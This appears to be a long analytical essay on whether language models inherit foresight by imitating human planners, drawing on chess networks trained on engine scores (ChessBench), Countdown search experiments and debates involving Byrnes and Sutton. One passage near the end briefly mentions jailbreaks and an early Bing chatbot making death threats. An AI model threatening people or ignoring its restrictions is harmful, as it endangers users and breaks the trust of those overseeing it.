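# Inherited foresight in language models: what is learned by imitating people who planned ahead

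## How a text predictor can copy decisions that took foresight

Language models learn to continue text by training on large collections of writing. Much of that writing records decisions, such as those in recipes, contracts, building plans, medical advice and packing lists. Many of the people who made those decisions had first thought about what might go wrong. Foresight means choosing an action based on its expected effects. The hypothesis of inherited foresight is that a model's choices suit the future because the model imitates people who considered it. If that is right, a model could give far-sighted advice without looking ahead, much as chess networks trained on an engine's evaluations can play strong moves without running the engine's search.

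Suppose a woman is packing for a three-week winter crossing of a high plateau. Her party will get its drinking water by melting snow on a stove that burns liquid fuel under pressure from a hand pump. She realizes that the pump's seal could dry out and crack in the cold. The pump would then hold no pressure, the stove wouldn't light, and the party would have no water, a week's walk from the nearest road. So she writes "spare stove parts" on her packing list, and later she posts the list on a website. Developers train a language model on that page and billions of others. When someone asks the model what to take on a winter expedition, its answer includes "spare stove parts".

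The advice is good, and it suits a future in which a stove breaks. A person once imagined that future, but it doesn't follow that anything in the model did.

### Prediction as imitation

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). A token is a word or a piece of one. After "spare stove", a model might give "parts" a probability of 0.6 and "fuel" 0.1. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. Training reduces the sum of −log p over all the tokens in the collection, and that sum has no term for stoves or for whether anyone came home.

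Pretraining, the first and largest stage, is this exercise on a huge scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training sets of leading models as immense numbers of examples from across the internet, which developers first clean and filter. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released their data along with their model, so *Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account of one case. The pretraining text is about 6 trillion tokens long, with about 76% from web pages and 14% from academic documents. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, in which the developers include instructions and "thinking traces", passages of step-by-step reasoning that lead to an answer.

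Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a program or a judge scores the results, and actions that scored well become more likely. A finished model therefore does not purely imitate human authors, and how much reinforcement learning contributes to current agents' abilities has to be considered separately.

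Pretraining itself is a kind of imitation learning: training a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The demonstrator is the person or program whose choices the system imitates, in this case everyone whose text is in the collection. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, treats each recorded choice as the right answer and trains the system to reproduce it. The outcome is a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. (One oddity follows. What the model imitates is somebody writing a packing list, which is a different activity from packing.)

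This description of imitation leaves out the woman's world model and her use of it for search. Her world model was an internal representation from which she could predict the results of an action, such as that a dry seal would mean no pressure and therefore no flame. Search means working out several possible continuations and comparing their results before acting. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) breaks search down into steps that a program can carry out. The program tries an action from the current state, computes the next state, checks whether that state is the goal and, if the line looks bad, backtracks to an earlier state and tries something else. Search needs some sort of world model to compute the next state, but a system might well have a world model and never use it to choose an action.

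### The product of foresight without its exercise

A printed packing list helps people prepare for a broken stove because the woman who wrote it exercised foresight, working out what they would need if the stove broke. The list contains only the product of that foresight, a choice that suits what is coming.

Biologists need the same distinction for animals. In *Instinct vs. Insight*, an excerpt from their 2022 book on foresight, Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley point out that a young squirrel stores food before it has lived through a winter, and they attribute this to instinct. Their example of the greylag goose shows the drawback of relying on instinct. When an egg rolls out of her nest, she stretches her neck over it and pulls it back with her bill. If an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, she still finishes the movement, and she will use the same routine on a cube-shaped toy.

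The comparison is imperfect because someone foresaw the broken stove, whereas squirrels hoard for winter because natural selection favored the ones that happened to do so. Copied advice can therefore cover a mishap that has never happened to anyone, which instinct could do only by luck. But the foresight was in the person who first gave the advice, and copying it doesn't give the copier any.

Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, note that instinctive hoarding serves an animal well for as long as the environmental pattern lasts. When the pattern breaks, an animal that can only follow it is worse off than one with more flexible means. They therefore look for foresight in new situations, and recommend tests in which an animal must transfer what it knows from one domain to another. They specifically want evidence of "mental time travel", the imagining of a particular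 future event, and they want to rule out chance, inborn tendencies, learned associations and inference from general knowledge before accepting it. A planner who reasons that seals tend to crack in the cold, and packs accordingly, would not meet that standard, though she would still be choosing based on expected consequences. Their method of testing for foresight in new situations can also be applied to language models, even if the requirement of mental time travel does not apply.

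### Three ways to arrive at the same line

A system could come to write "spare stove parts" in at least these ways:

- By a stored answer. It recalls a choice that someone already made. The request resembles the woman's page, and the line from her page comes out.
- By a learned rule. It applies a regularity distilled from many choices. Thousands of lists pair stoves with spare parts or, more generally, pair long trips with spares for whatever the party cannot do without.
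- By run-time look-ahead. It works out the consequences now: what happens on this trip if the pump fails, and what would prevent it.

Psychologists make similar distinctions for people and animals. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of a commuter whose usual road is under construction, who sometimes plans a new route and sometimes follows the old one anyway. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a habit system that stores the average reward from each action. Looking up these averages takes little computation, but after a change they stay wrong until the animal has experienced the new results. A planning system searches a causal model, which takes much more computation but lets it adjust at once. The stored answer most closely resembles what *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* calls episodic control, in which an agent acts from memories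 of single episodes. The comparison is imperfect because an animal's habits summarize its own rewards, while a pretrained model's rules summarize what people chose to write.

On the ordinary trip, all three routes lead to the same words, so a reader cannot tell from the words alone which route the system took. Suppose instead that no fuel is on sale at the starting point or along the way, and that the party is arriving by passenger plane, where stove fuel is forbidden.

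A predictor that stored the answer repeats it, recommending spare stove parts and perhaps "buy fuel on arrival" if the woman's page included that too. If the predictor learned a rule, its advice depends on which rule. "Stove, therefore spare parts" produces the same advice about parts. "Where there are no shops, bring everything you will burn or eat" produces advice to pack three weeks' fuel, which is sensible for a party travelling by car but useless to this one, which can't take fuel on the plane. A predictor that looks ahead would work out that the party can't use the stove unless somebody ships fuel ahead by a permitted route, since there is none on sale. Without that shipment, there is no reason to bring the stove or its spare parts. The food has to be edible cold, and because the party can't melt snow, it needs a route with running water, or another season. Several items on the list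 change together, and the spare parts, which were good advice before, come off it.

Even a perfect revised list would not show whether the model looked ahead or applied a learned rule. Hikers who travel without a stove have written about it at length, so a model may have learned a rule for that as well. A rule learned from enough cases can match look-ahead on everything those cases cover, so the test can separate the two only in situations the writers did not cover. A wrong list is ambiguous too, because a system that does look ahead will still pack the wrong things if its world model has airlines accepting stove fuel. The two routes also mix, since look-ahead uses learned rules as its steps, and a person in a hurry will often take a stored plan and think through only the one item that looks doubtful.

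Experiments on birds have the same problem. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the sense of time, describes a test in which eight scrub-jays learned that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. Until then they had been given only powdered food, which they could not store, so they could not have been rewarded for storing it in the right place. Then one evening, without warning, the experimenters gave them whole food items. The birds stored an average of about 16 in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other. A habit learned from past rewards for storing cannot easily explain this difference. But *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that some of the findings from such tests have failed to replicate, and that critics deny the tests show human-like foresight.

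### What reaches the page

How much foresight a model could learn from text depends on what people wrote down. Often they record only the decision, such as "spare pump seal" on a packing list. Sometimes the writer also gives her reasons, as in a forum post about how seals behave in the cold and why she carries a second one. Sometimes people also record what happened next, such as that the pump lost pressure on day nine and the party fitted the spare seal and lost an hour.

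A model can learn different things from each of these. Bare decisions are enough to teach it what people pack. Written reasons are examples of people looking ahead, and a model that learns to continue them learns to produce text of the same form, which may or may not serve the same function. Trip reports connect actions to results, so they can help a model learn a world model even when the writer foresaw nothing.

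Much of what goes into a decision is never written down. In Andreas's simplified picture, an author has beliefs and desires, forms an intention from them, and produces an utterance, but only the utterance enters the training set. The woman may have considered a second stove and rejected it because of its weight, but her list doesn't mention it. The list also omits her private knowledge that this particular pump leaked last winter and that her companion can mend one with gloves on. Most failures are probably missing from the training set too. A party that turned back on the second day because it lacked a seal seems less likely to publish its packing list, though this is a guess.

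Gandhi and colleagues claim that most training data show the outcome of a decision but not the process, and they measured how much this omission can hurt performance in a small, artificial setting. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained two versions of a 250-million-parameter network from scratch on 500,000 puzzles, one using only clean solutions and the other using the full working of simple solver programs, including dead ends and backtracking. Only about 57% of the solver records reached the target. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on clean solutions solved 26% of the puzzles, while the one trained on solver records solved 51%, despite having fewer correct solutions to learn from. This is good evidence that a network can learn things from rejected options that it does not learn from finished answers.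 But Countdown has exact rules, and programs wrote out the dead ends in a uniform notation. The experiment also doesn't show how badly web text lacks rejected options, since people sometimes argue through their abandoned plans in public.

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) tries to restore the reasoning that web text leaves out, treating the text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web pages and add the background knowledge and reasoning steps that the writers had left unsaid. A model of 1.1 billion parameters, trained further on the expanded pages, scored 25.4% on a test of competition mathematics, against 5.7% after training on the raw pages. Some of this gain must come from the stronger model's help, because training on step-by-step paraphrases of the same material already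 raised the score to 19.4%. The inserted thoughts are also guesses at what the writers had in mind, which is fine for teaching mathematics but makes them poor evidence of how anyone actually planned.

Researchers still use the technique. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) includes a prompt for getting a model to add the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim in a web document. Olmo 3's training data also contains thinking traces. Although the example of the woman and her list still fits most pretraining text, some recent models likely learned part of their written-out reasoning from text with no human planner directly behind it.

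Views differ on what a model gains from text written by people who planned ahead. One view is that only the writers exercised foresight, and the model reproduces the results. Another is that the model simulates writers who look ahead, so it repeats some of their looking ahead as it generates text. A third is that predicting the text can require more foresight than the writers had, because the text also records outcomes that surprised them.

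## Chess networks trained on an engine's verdicts

In chess, researchers can study inherited foresight with a demonstrator whose methods they know, an engine that chooses its moves by search. They can train a network on the engine's results, have it play without searching, and measure how much of the engine's strength it has picked up.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at Google DeepMind, described it in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, and released the data as ChessBench. The planning is amortized in the sense that the researchers ran the engine's search once, when they labelled the training data, and every later use of the network draws on that computation.

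### Fifteen billion scored moves

The researchers downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They extracted the positions and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. They then ran Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, and trained on its scores rather than on the moves people had chosen. Stockfish scored 15.3 billion moves, about 29 per position, which would have taken 8,864 days (about 24 years) without parallel computing.

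Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this to a win percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position comes out at 50%, and an advantage worth one pawn at about 59%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate it reports the number of moves to mate instead, and the researchers recorded all such cases as 100%. (This simplification caused trouble later.)

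They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. Each input was a 77-character description of the position, with almost no information about earlier moves. For the two targets that involve values, the researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into bins, usually 128, and had the network predict a probability for each bin.

Write s for the position, a for a move, z for a bin and P for the network's predicted probability. Q(s, a) is Stockfish's win percentage for a move, and V(s) is its win percentage for the player whose turn it is. The target q(z) is a narrow hump of probability around the bin that contains Stockfish's value. The three training targets are:

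- **The value of a move.** Training minimizes −Σ q(z) log P(z | s, a), summed over the bins, with q centred on Q(s, a). To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value.
- **The value of a position.** Training minimizes −Σ q(z) log P(z | s), with q centred on V(s). To play, a program works out the position after each legal move and runs the network on it. It picks the move that leads to the lowest expected value, because the next turn, and therefore the value, is the opponent's.
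- **The engine's chosen move.** This is a*(s), the legal move with the highest Q(s, a). Training minimizes −log P(a* | s). To play, a program runs the network once and picks the most probable legal move.

Training on the chosen move is behaviour cloning, and its loss has the same form as a language model's, with the position in place of the preceding text and the move in place of the next token.

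Ruoss and colleagues describe their policies as using no explicit search. That is fair, but playing from position values is close to explicit search, since the program tries each move and compares the values of the resulting positions. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as emulating "a search of depth 1". With move values, the program also compares all the legal moves, but the network has to predict how good each one is without seeing the resulting position.

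### What a chosen move leaves out

The comparison of the three targets is the most useful result for thinking about text. Ruoss and colleagues compared them using small networks of 9 million parameters, first with labels from the same 1 million games and then with 40 million labels for each target. The Elo columns give playing strength relative to the chosen-move network. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

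| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with engine's top move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of a position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Chosen move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

When the networks train on the same games, the move-value network gets about 29 times as many labels as the others. When they all get the same number of labels, its lead over the position-value network disappears, but the chosen-move network remains about 250 points behind both.

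The researchers' main explanation is that a chosen-move label records only which move the engine ranked first and omits the rest of its evaluation. Naming one move out of 29 conveys at most log₂ 29, or about 4.9 bits. Placing each of 29 moves in one of 128 bins conveys up to 29 × 7 = 203 bits, although the true figure is lower because the values of moves in one position are related. The chosen-move loss also penalizes probability placed on a move that is nearly as good as much as probability placed on one that loses the queen. This may be why the chosen-move network picks the engine's move almost as often as the position-value network does, yet solves far fewer puzzles, where one bad move ruins the solution.

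But a program using values also runs its network about 30 times per turn, while one using chosen moves runs it once. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tried both methods with a single network. The network reached an Elo of 2374 when the program played its top-ranked move, and 2466 when the program used it to evaluate the position after each legal move. So some of the 250-point gap in the ChessBench comparison probably comes from the extra evaluations rather than the labels.

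Ruoss and colleagues suspected that training on the engine's whole distribution over moves could largely close the gap. The Chessformer result gives this some support. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on how Leela Chess Zero, another searching engine, had divided its search among the possible moves. Running only once per turn, the network achieved a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. The richer labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers also designed the network's architecture specifically for chess.

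A larger network does not seem to make up for poorer labels. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench's chosen moves alone. It solved 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary puzzles and reached a rating of about 1550 in bullet chess (very fast games) on Lichess, better than 48.5% of players. The ChessBench figures come from different puzzles and opponents, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

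### How much of the engine's strength the network acquired

The largest ChessBench network, trained on move values from all 10 million games, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans, but only 2299 against bots. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the engine that had labelled its data. In a tournament among programs, the engine was rated 2711 on a scale that the researchers set by fixing the network at 2299, its rating against bots. The gap of 412 points implies an expected score of about 9% for the network against the engine.

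Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points between the network's ratings against humans and against bots. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid defeat. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Both samples were modest, with 174 games against humans and 228 against bots.

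The paper calls a rating of 2895 "grandmaster level". In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label for networks of this kind. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ones, and that nobody has tested such networks in long games. Apart from online blitz, the only games against a human they could find were five between one of Leela's networks and a person rated above 2100. The network won all five, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

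The ChessBench network also had help from Stockfish in its Lichess games. If the network gave all of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program checked this with Stockfish, and if Stockfish confirmed it, the program played the move Stockfish rated highest. The network had to reach those winning positions by itself, but it didn't always have to finish the game.

The network looks closer to its teacher in puzzle scores than in the tournament results. Puzzles are unusual positions in which one move is clearly better than the rest. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points.

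Networks without search have improved since 2024. In 2026 tests by Monroe and colleagues, the better version of their network solved 97.2% of the ChessBench puzzles, compared with 94.2% for the 2024 network when they re-ran it. But results still get worse as the consequences of a move get more distant. Miłosz and colleagues tested a closely related Leela network on forced checkmates, running it once per turn and requiring every move to be right. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 92.6% of those in three and 58.0% of those in five. Longer mates require more correct moves, but at the mate-in-one error rate, playing five moves would lower the score by less than half a percentage point, so the drop comes mainly from the network being worse at finding the right move when mate is further away.

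### Why memorization does not explain the results

A network might in principle do well by memorizing positions and the engine's scores for them. Ruoss and colleagues checked how many of their test positions also appeared in training. In ordinary test games from a different month, 14.7% did, mostly from the first few moves, where few positions are possible and people repeat popular openings. Among the starting positions of the puzzles, 1.33% did. Even if the network had solved all of those puzzles from memory, they would account for at most 1.33 percentage points of its 95.4% puzzle accuracy.

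The overlap figures count only exact matches, so the network could still have relied on similar positions. But similarity is a risky guide in chess, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. To do well on new boards, the network must have learned which features matter and how they combine. Stored answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the remaining ones are learned rules and some form of look-ahead inside the network.

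Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method for estimating values. Their evidence shows only that it approximates the engine's scores, and a system can match many of a search's results by quite different means. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, one with 8 layers solved 79.5% and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. Adding more layers brought no further gain. They note that a transformer might use successive layers to carry out the repeated steps of a search, but a complicated rule for recognizing good positions could also need many layers. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from inside a network, which other researchers have since looked for in both chess networks and language models.

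### What the verdicts failed to pass on

Some of the network's weaknesses come from what its training data left out. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current position, so it cannot tell whether that position has occurred before. The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately cause such a draw, but the network still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

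The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one game, a 9-million-parameter version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Both moves led to a forced mate, so both were labeled 100%. The slower mate would have done no harm if the network had followed it through, but on the next turn it might start on a different winning line, and it sometimes kept switching until it drew or even lost. Stockfish had found a sequence of moves ending in mate, but the label the network learned from recorded only that the position was won.

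Other failures look more like limits in what the network learned. Experienced players who reviewed its games against bots traced most of its losses to a single tactical blunder in each game, such as taking a pawn with a bishop that the opponent could then trap. The 9-million-parameter version was rated 2054 at ordinary chess but 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, so much of what it had learned did not carry over.

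Miłosz and colleagues describe a more general problem with imitating a search. The training games come from a player that searches, but the network plays without search, so it makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. The engine's value for a move also assumes strong play afterwards. A sacrifice may give a 90% chance of winning to a player who will find the next four moves, and a much lower chance to one who won't. Human advice has the same weakness, since packing a spare pump seal helps only if somebody in the party can fit it.

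### How human text differs from the engine's labels

A packing engine that worked as Stockfish did for ChessBench would estimate the party's chance of getting home safely with each item the woman might pack for her winter crossing. It might give 97% for the spare seal, 95% for a second stove and 90% for a third novel. It would do the same for half a billion other trips. A network trained on those numbers would learn how much each item matters and how that changes with the trip.

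Her real packing list has no scores and leaves out the options she rejected. It corresponds to the chosen-move labels in the ChessBench comparison, which produced the weakest player.

Web text also varies more in quality than ChessBench's labels, which all came from one engine with fixed settings. The engine scored terrible moves as terrible, so a network could learn from them as well as from good ones. The web has packing lists by experienced polar travellers and by people who have never slept in a tent, usually without a label to distinguish them. A language model learns to predict both, though it may learn to tell them apart from clues such as the writer's vocabulary or the site.

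The chess network's input includes everything Stockfish's verdict depends on except the history of the game. A language model isn't given what a writer privately knew, such as the woman's experience with her leaking pump. If a second traveller with the same route and season leaves out the spare parts, the text doesn't show whether he was careless or had a better pump. A model can at best learn from such cases how often people pack the parts. This problem is very common in text, and the chess network's trouble with repeated positions is a small example of it.

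All of this suggests that text should pass on foresight less efficiently than ChessBench did, but text can also include explanations. A score of 59% comes with no reason, so the network has to find the underlying regularities in billions of separate numbers. A forum post can explain such a regularity directly, and a model that learns why pump seals fail in the cold can apply that to water filters. Experiments in which small models learned from written-out reasoning suggest that such text can be valuable, though they covered only arithmetic puzzles and mathematics.

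Text also records what actually happened, whereas ChessBench's labels are all predictions by Stockfish, so the network learned the engine's errors too. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position in which Stockfish, after examining 11 billion positions, still judged its opponent to be seven pawns behind. The game ended in a draw. Their own network, which had learned from the results of games as well as from search, put the chance of a draw at 76%. They picked this one position to show their network at its best, but it illustrates how results can contain information that a forecaster missed, as when a trip report mentions a needed item that wasn't on the packing list.

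It is unclear how much written reasons help in chess itself. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter network only on the moves of human games and matched it against ChessGPT-base, a language model 13 times its size that was trained on chess books and forum posts as well as games. The smaller network won 158 games, drew 32 and lost 10. The two also differed in how much they had trained and in how they represented the board, so the reasons in ChessGPT-base's training text may have helped it, but not enough to make up for the other differences.

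### A language model that learned chess from text

The ChessBench results also include one language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI trained on text and then tuned to follow instructions. As far as is known, it had no special training on Stockfish's scores. Ruoss and colleagues gave it the moves of the game so far, in the notation used for published game records, and had it supply the next move. It reached a Lichess rating of 1755 over 181 games, mostly against bots. It solved 66.5% of the 10,000 puzzles, fewer than the largest ChessBench network. The move-choosing network of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, solved 56.1% without search.

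So a model trained to predict text can acquire moderate skill in a game that rewards looking ahead. Its rating is 544 points below that of the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network, which was rated 2299 against bots. A gap in this direction is expected from the comparison of labels. But the two systems also differ in size, training data, input and almost everything else, so the gap does not measure how much worse text is than engine labels for training.

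It is also unclear whose foresight the model inherited, because OpenAI has not published the training data, which may include games by engines. Organizers of engine championships put the games online, and two of the positions Monroe and Chalmers discuss come from such games. Lichess's public archive includes games by bots, which Badanin had to filter out to collect human games. Strong human players also memorize openings they have checked with engines. Some of the model's good moves may therefore come from an engine's search, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how many.

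GPT-3.5 appears to have learned a good deal about human play in particular. Monroe and colleagues report that it predicted 53.7% of the moves in a test set of human blitz games. Maia-2, a network built for that purpose, predicted 52.0%, though it could not see the earlier moves. Their own Maia-3 reached 57.1%. Badanin's network shows that a model can learn to play reasonably well without training on any games by registered bots. It trained on 1.07 billion games between people rated at least 1800 and reached 1837 on a scale set by a weakened Stockfish, which is not comparable with Lichess ratings. These results do not settle whether such networks can outplay the people they imitate.

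There is no clear evidence that general knowledge and written-out reasoning have made later language models strong at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, written in April 2026 or later, reports that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. It names OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition, as the best reasoning model at chess. Badanin, writing in October 2026, still calls general-purpose language models weak players. Part of his evidence is a 2025 test in which none of them beat a network that imitates players rated around 1100, but that test is too old to show much about the newest models.

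Specialized training can do much better. Badanin describes Queen, a system that connects a chess network to a language model. It reaches an Elo of 2697 and explains its moves. He also describes C1, a language model with 4 billion parameters that was trained on experts' explanations and then with reinforcement learning. It solved 48.1% of its chess problems, more than most open models and many commercial ones. This is some evidence that explanations help, but because C1 also used reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much of its skill came from the experts.

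## The view that the foresight belongs to the writers

A language model's advice to take spare stove parts is good because a woman once thought about a pump failing in the cold. On this view, nearly everything competent that a model writes is competent for the same reason, that the people it imitates had looked ahead. The view comes in two versions. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, claims that the models' competence came from imitating people. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, adds that the models have no world model of their own. Byrnes credits them with deep knowledge, so an argument that refutes Sutton's claim may not refute Byrnes's.

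### Imitation as a shortcut

Byrnes takes his question from *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled. Because the world has structure, the same subtasks keep turning up, and a capable AI must contain solutions to many of them. Tailcalled asks what process put those solutions there.

One such process is what the essay calls consequentialism, meaning considering what various actions would lead to and searching for one that works, not the ethical theory. For example, someone who moves a chair to sit on it would have left it alone if they had expected it to break. Consequentialism requires a good model of what follows from each action, which the essay considers perhaps the greatest difficulty.

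A system that copies capable people picks up useful behaviour without having to find out for itself what works. It learns from text both facts that people state outright, such as the capital of Germany, and skills that show up only as regularities. For example, the right answer usually follows "2+2" in text, so a model that predicts such text well has to pick up some arithmetic.

A model can inherit foresight from the people who rate its answers as well as from the writers of its training text. In the essay's account of ChatGPT's training, a rater who marked down a harmful suggestion reasoned that it would do harm, without trying it, and OpenAI adjusted the model accordingly. Training is different when a program carries out the model's actions and scores the results, because the results can include something nobody anticipated.

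The essay's author has also described a simple case. Someone works out the expected value of every action in every situation and writes the numbers in a table. A device then looks up the current situation and picks the action with the highest number. The device maximizes expected value, but only the person who filled in the table considered the consequences. ChessBench comes close to this, since Stockfish fills in the table and the network learns a compressed, fallible version of it.

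### Does all competence go back to choice by consequences?

The essay also claims that consequentialism is the root of all capabilities, and gives two reasons. One is a survey of the known methods. Ordinary programming gets its competence from the programmer, imitation from the demonstrator and rating from the rater. The methods that don't borrow their competence this way are all forms of consequentialism in the essay's broad sense, including human deliberation, reinforcement learning and evolution, which the essay calls a very inefficient consequentialist.

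The other reason comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no method of search or learning beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method is therefore competent only when it fits a particular environment, and whatever produces that fit must use information about the environment. The essay concludes that this need for information is enough on its own to make consequentialism seem necessary.

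The theorems don't support that much. Information about an environment can arrive without anyone choosing anything, as when a century of temperature records shows how cold the plateau gets. The essay recommends training on recordings of the world to build a world model. In the comments, its author mostly accepts a reader's point that choosing by consequences uses world models but does not produce them. The main exception he gives is systems with built-in curiosity, which act to find the gaps in their models. So competence requires both a world model and a way to choose actions, and the argument from information doesn't show that the model came from choosing by consequences.

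The survey has a different weakness. The essay defines "consequentialist" so broadly that the term covers markets and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Pretraining is gradient descent, so under this definition a pretrained model's competence could come from its own training and would not need a human source.

The essay can avoid this problem by specifying which consequences matter. Gradient descent selects weights only for their effect on prediction error, whereas the woman selected for whether people on the plateau would have water to drink. The survey then supports the narrower claim that a pretrained model's advice suits its readers' purposes because people with similar purposes wrote the training text. This seems right for most advice, and it is enough for the hypothesis of inherited foresight.

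### Byrnes's two explanations of competence

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that if an AI writes something that forms part of a skilful plan to achieve something impressive, there must be an explanation, because random output would almost never do that. By February 2026 Byrnes was arguing that only two explanations work in practice. Either the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, or it does what skilled people would do because its developers trained it to predict those people.

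He concedes that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, but doubts it could lead to superintelligence. He thinks there is no further option because, if there were, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is reasonable evidence about the state of the field, but it can't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

The two explanations can also overlap. The Countdown network of Gandhi and colleagues learned to write out its own search by imitating a solver's records. Byrnes's scheme would explain that competence by imitation, which is correct about its origin, but the network could still be searching.

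For current language models, Byrnes puts the share of imitation at 99% and leaves the other 1% to post-training. He supports the figure with an example whose numbers he admits are partly made up. Suppose a network with random weights would produce a correct answer to a hard request for a proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. In bits, the contributions are:

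pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156

everything afterwards: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8

That gives pretraining 95% rather than 99%, but the exact figure matters less than what the 156 bits include. Much of the improvement from random characters to a correct proof is in spelling, grammar and notation, which a model that wrote fluent but worthless proofs would also have learned. So the calculation can't show how much of a model's foresight comes from pretraining. Someone who needs the proof would also care a great deal about the later improvement, from one success in a thousand attempts to about one in three.

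### How an observed sentence becomes behaviour

Byrnes has a better argument, based on how pretraining works. Training makes a model more likely to output whatever came next in the text, so an observation turns directly into a behaviour. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation because he thinks nothing like it happens in people. Someone who listens to another person talk learns to predict sounds, but to speak she has to send commands to her larynx, and she has no straightforward way to translate the predicted sounds into those commands.

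Byrnes says people imitate one another because they want to, consciously or not, and he traces this desire to reward signals in the brain. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model, however, copies without wanting anything. Asked for the largest island in Indonesia, it may continue with more trivia questions, because questions like that often come from quizzes in its training text.

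A person who reads the woman's packing list learns that she takes spare stove parts, but he still has to decide whether to take them himself. If he asks whether his own stove has a pump, he is using his own foresight. Pretraining has no such step. The model learns to write the line, and if the line suits the next traveller, that is because the woman wrote it to suit a trip like his.

The argument explains training well, but it doesn't establish what the network computes when it later writes the line. It also applies more obviously to writing a packing list than to packing a bag. That difference between writing and acting disappears for an agent that acts by typing commands into a computer, because a model that has learned to continue records of such commands has learned to issue them.

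Byrnes himself claims only that a model outputs what people would output under *similar* circumstances, and he cautions that a network may not judge similarity as people do. He mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He also notes that much of the training data is fiction or raw data dumps, which are poor guides to how people behave.

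Byrnes rejects the label "stochastic parrots", which implies that language models only recombine words. He thinks they have deep as well as wide understanding, but that almost all of it comes from pretraining. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he proposes a test in which developers would train a model on data without linear algebra or anything that builds on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail on tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. The concepts depend on one another, and the model would have to make sense of them within the fixed number of processing steps it performs for each token, using weights that never change.

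A critic in the same discussion replied that the model could write down partial insights and read them back, which adds steps, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can use. Byrnes answered that the model would find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it. Success would count against his view of where the model's understanding comes from, because no one in its training data could have shown it how to use a matrix.

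### Sutton's claim that the models have no world model

In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system must build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed, saying that the models mimic people, who are the ones with a model of the world. He said a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

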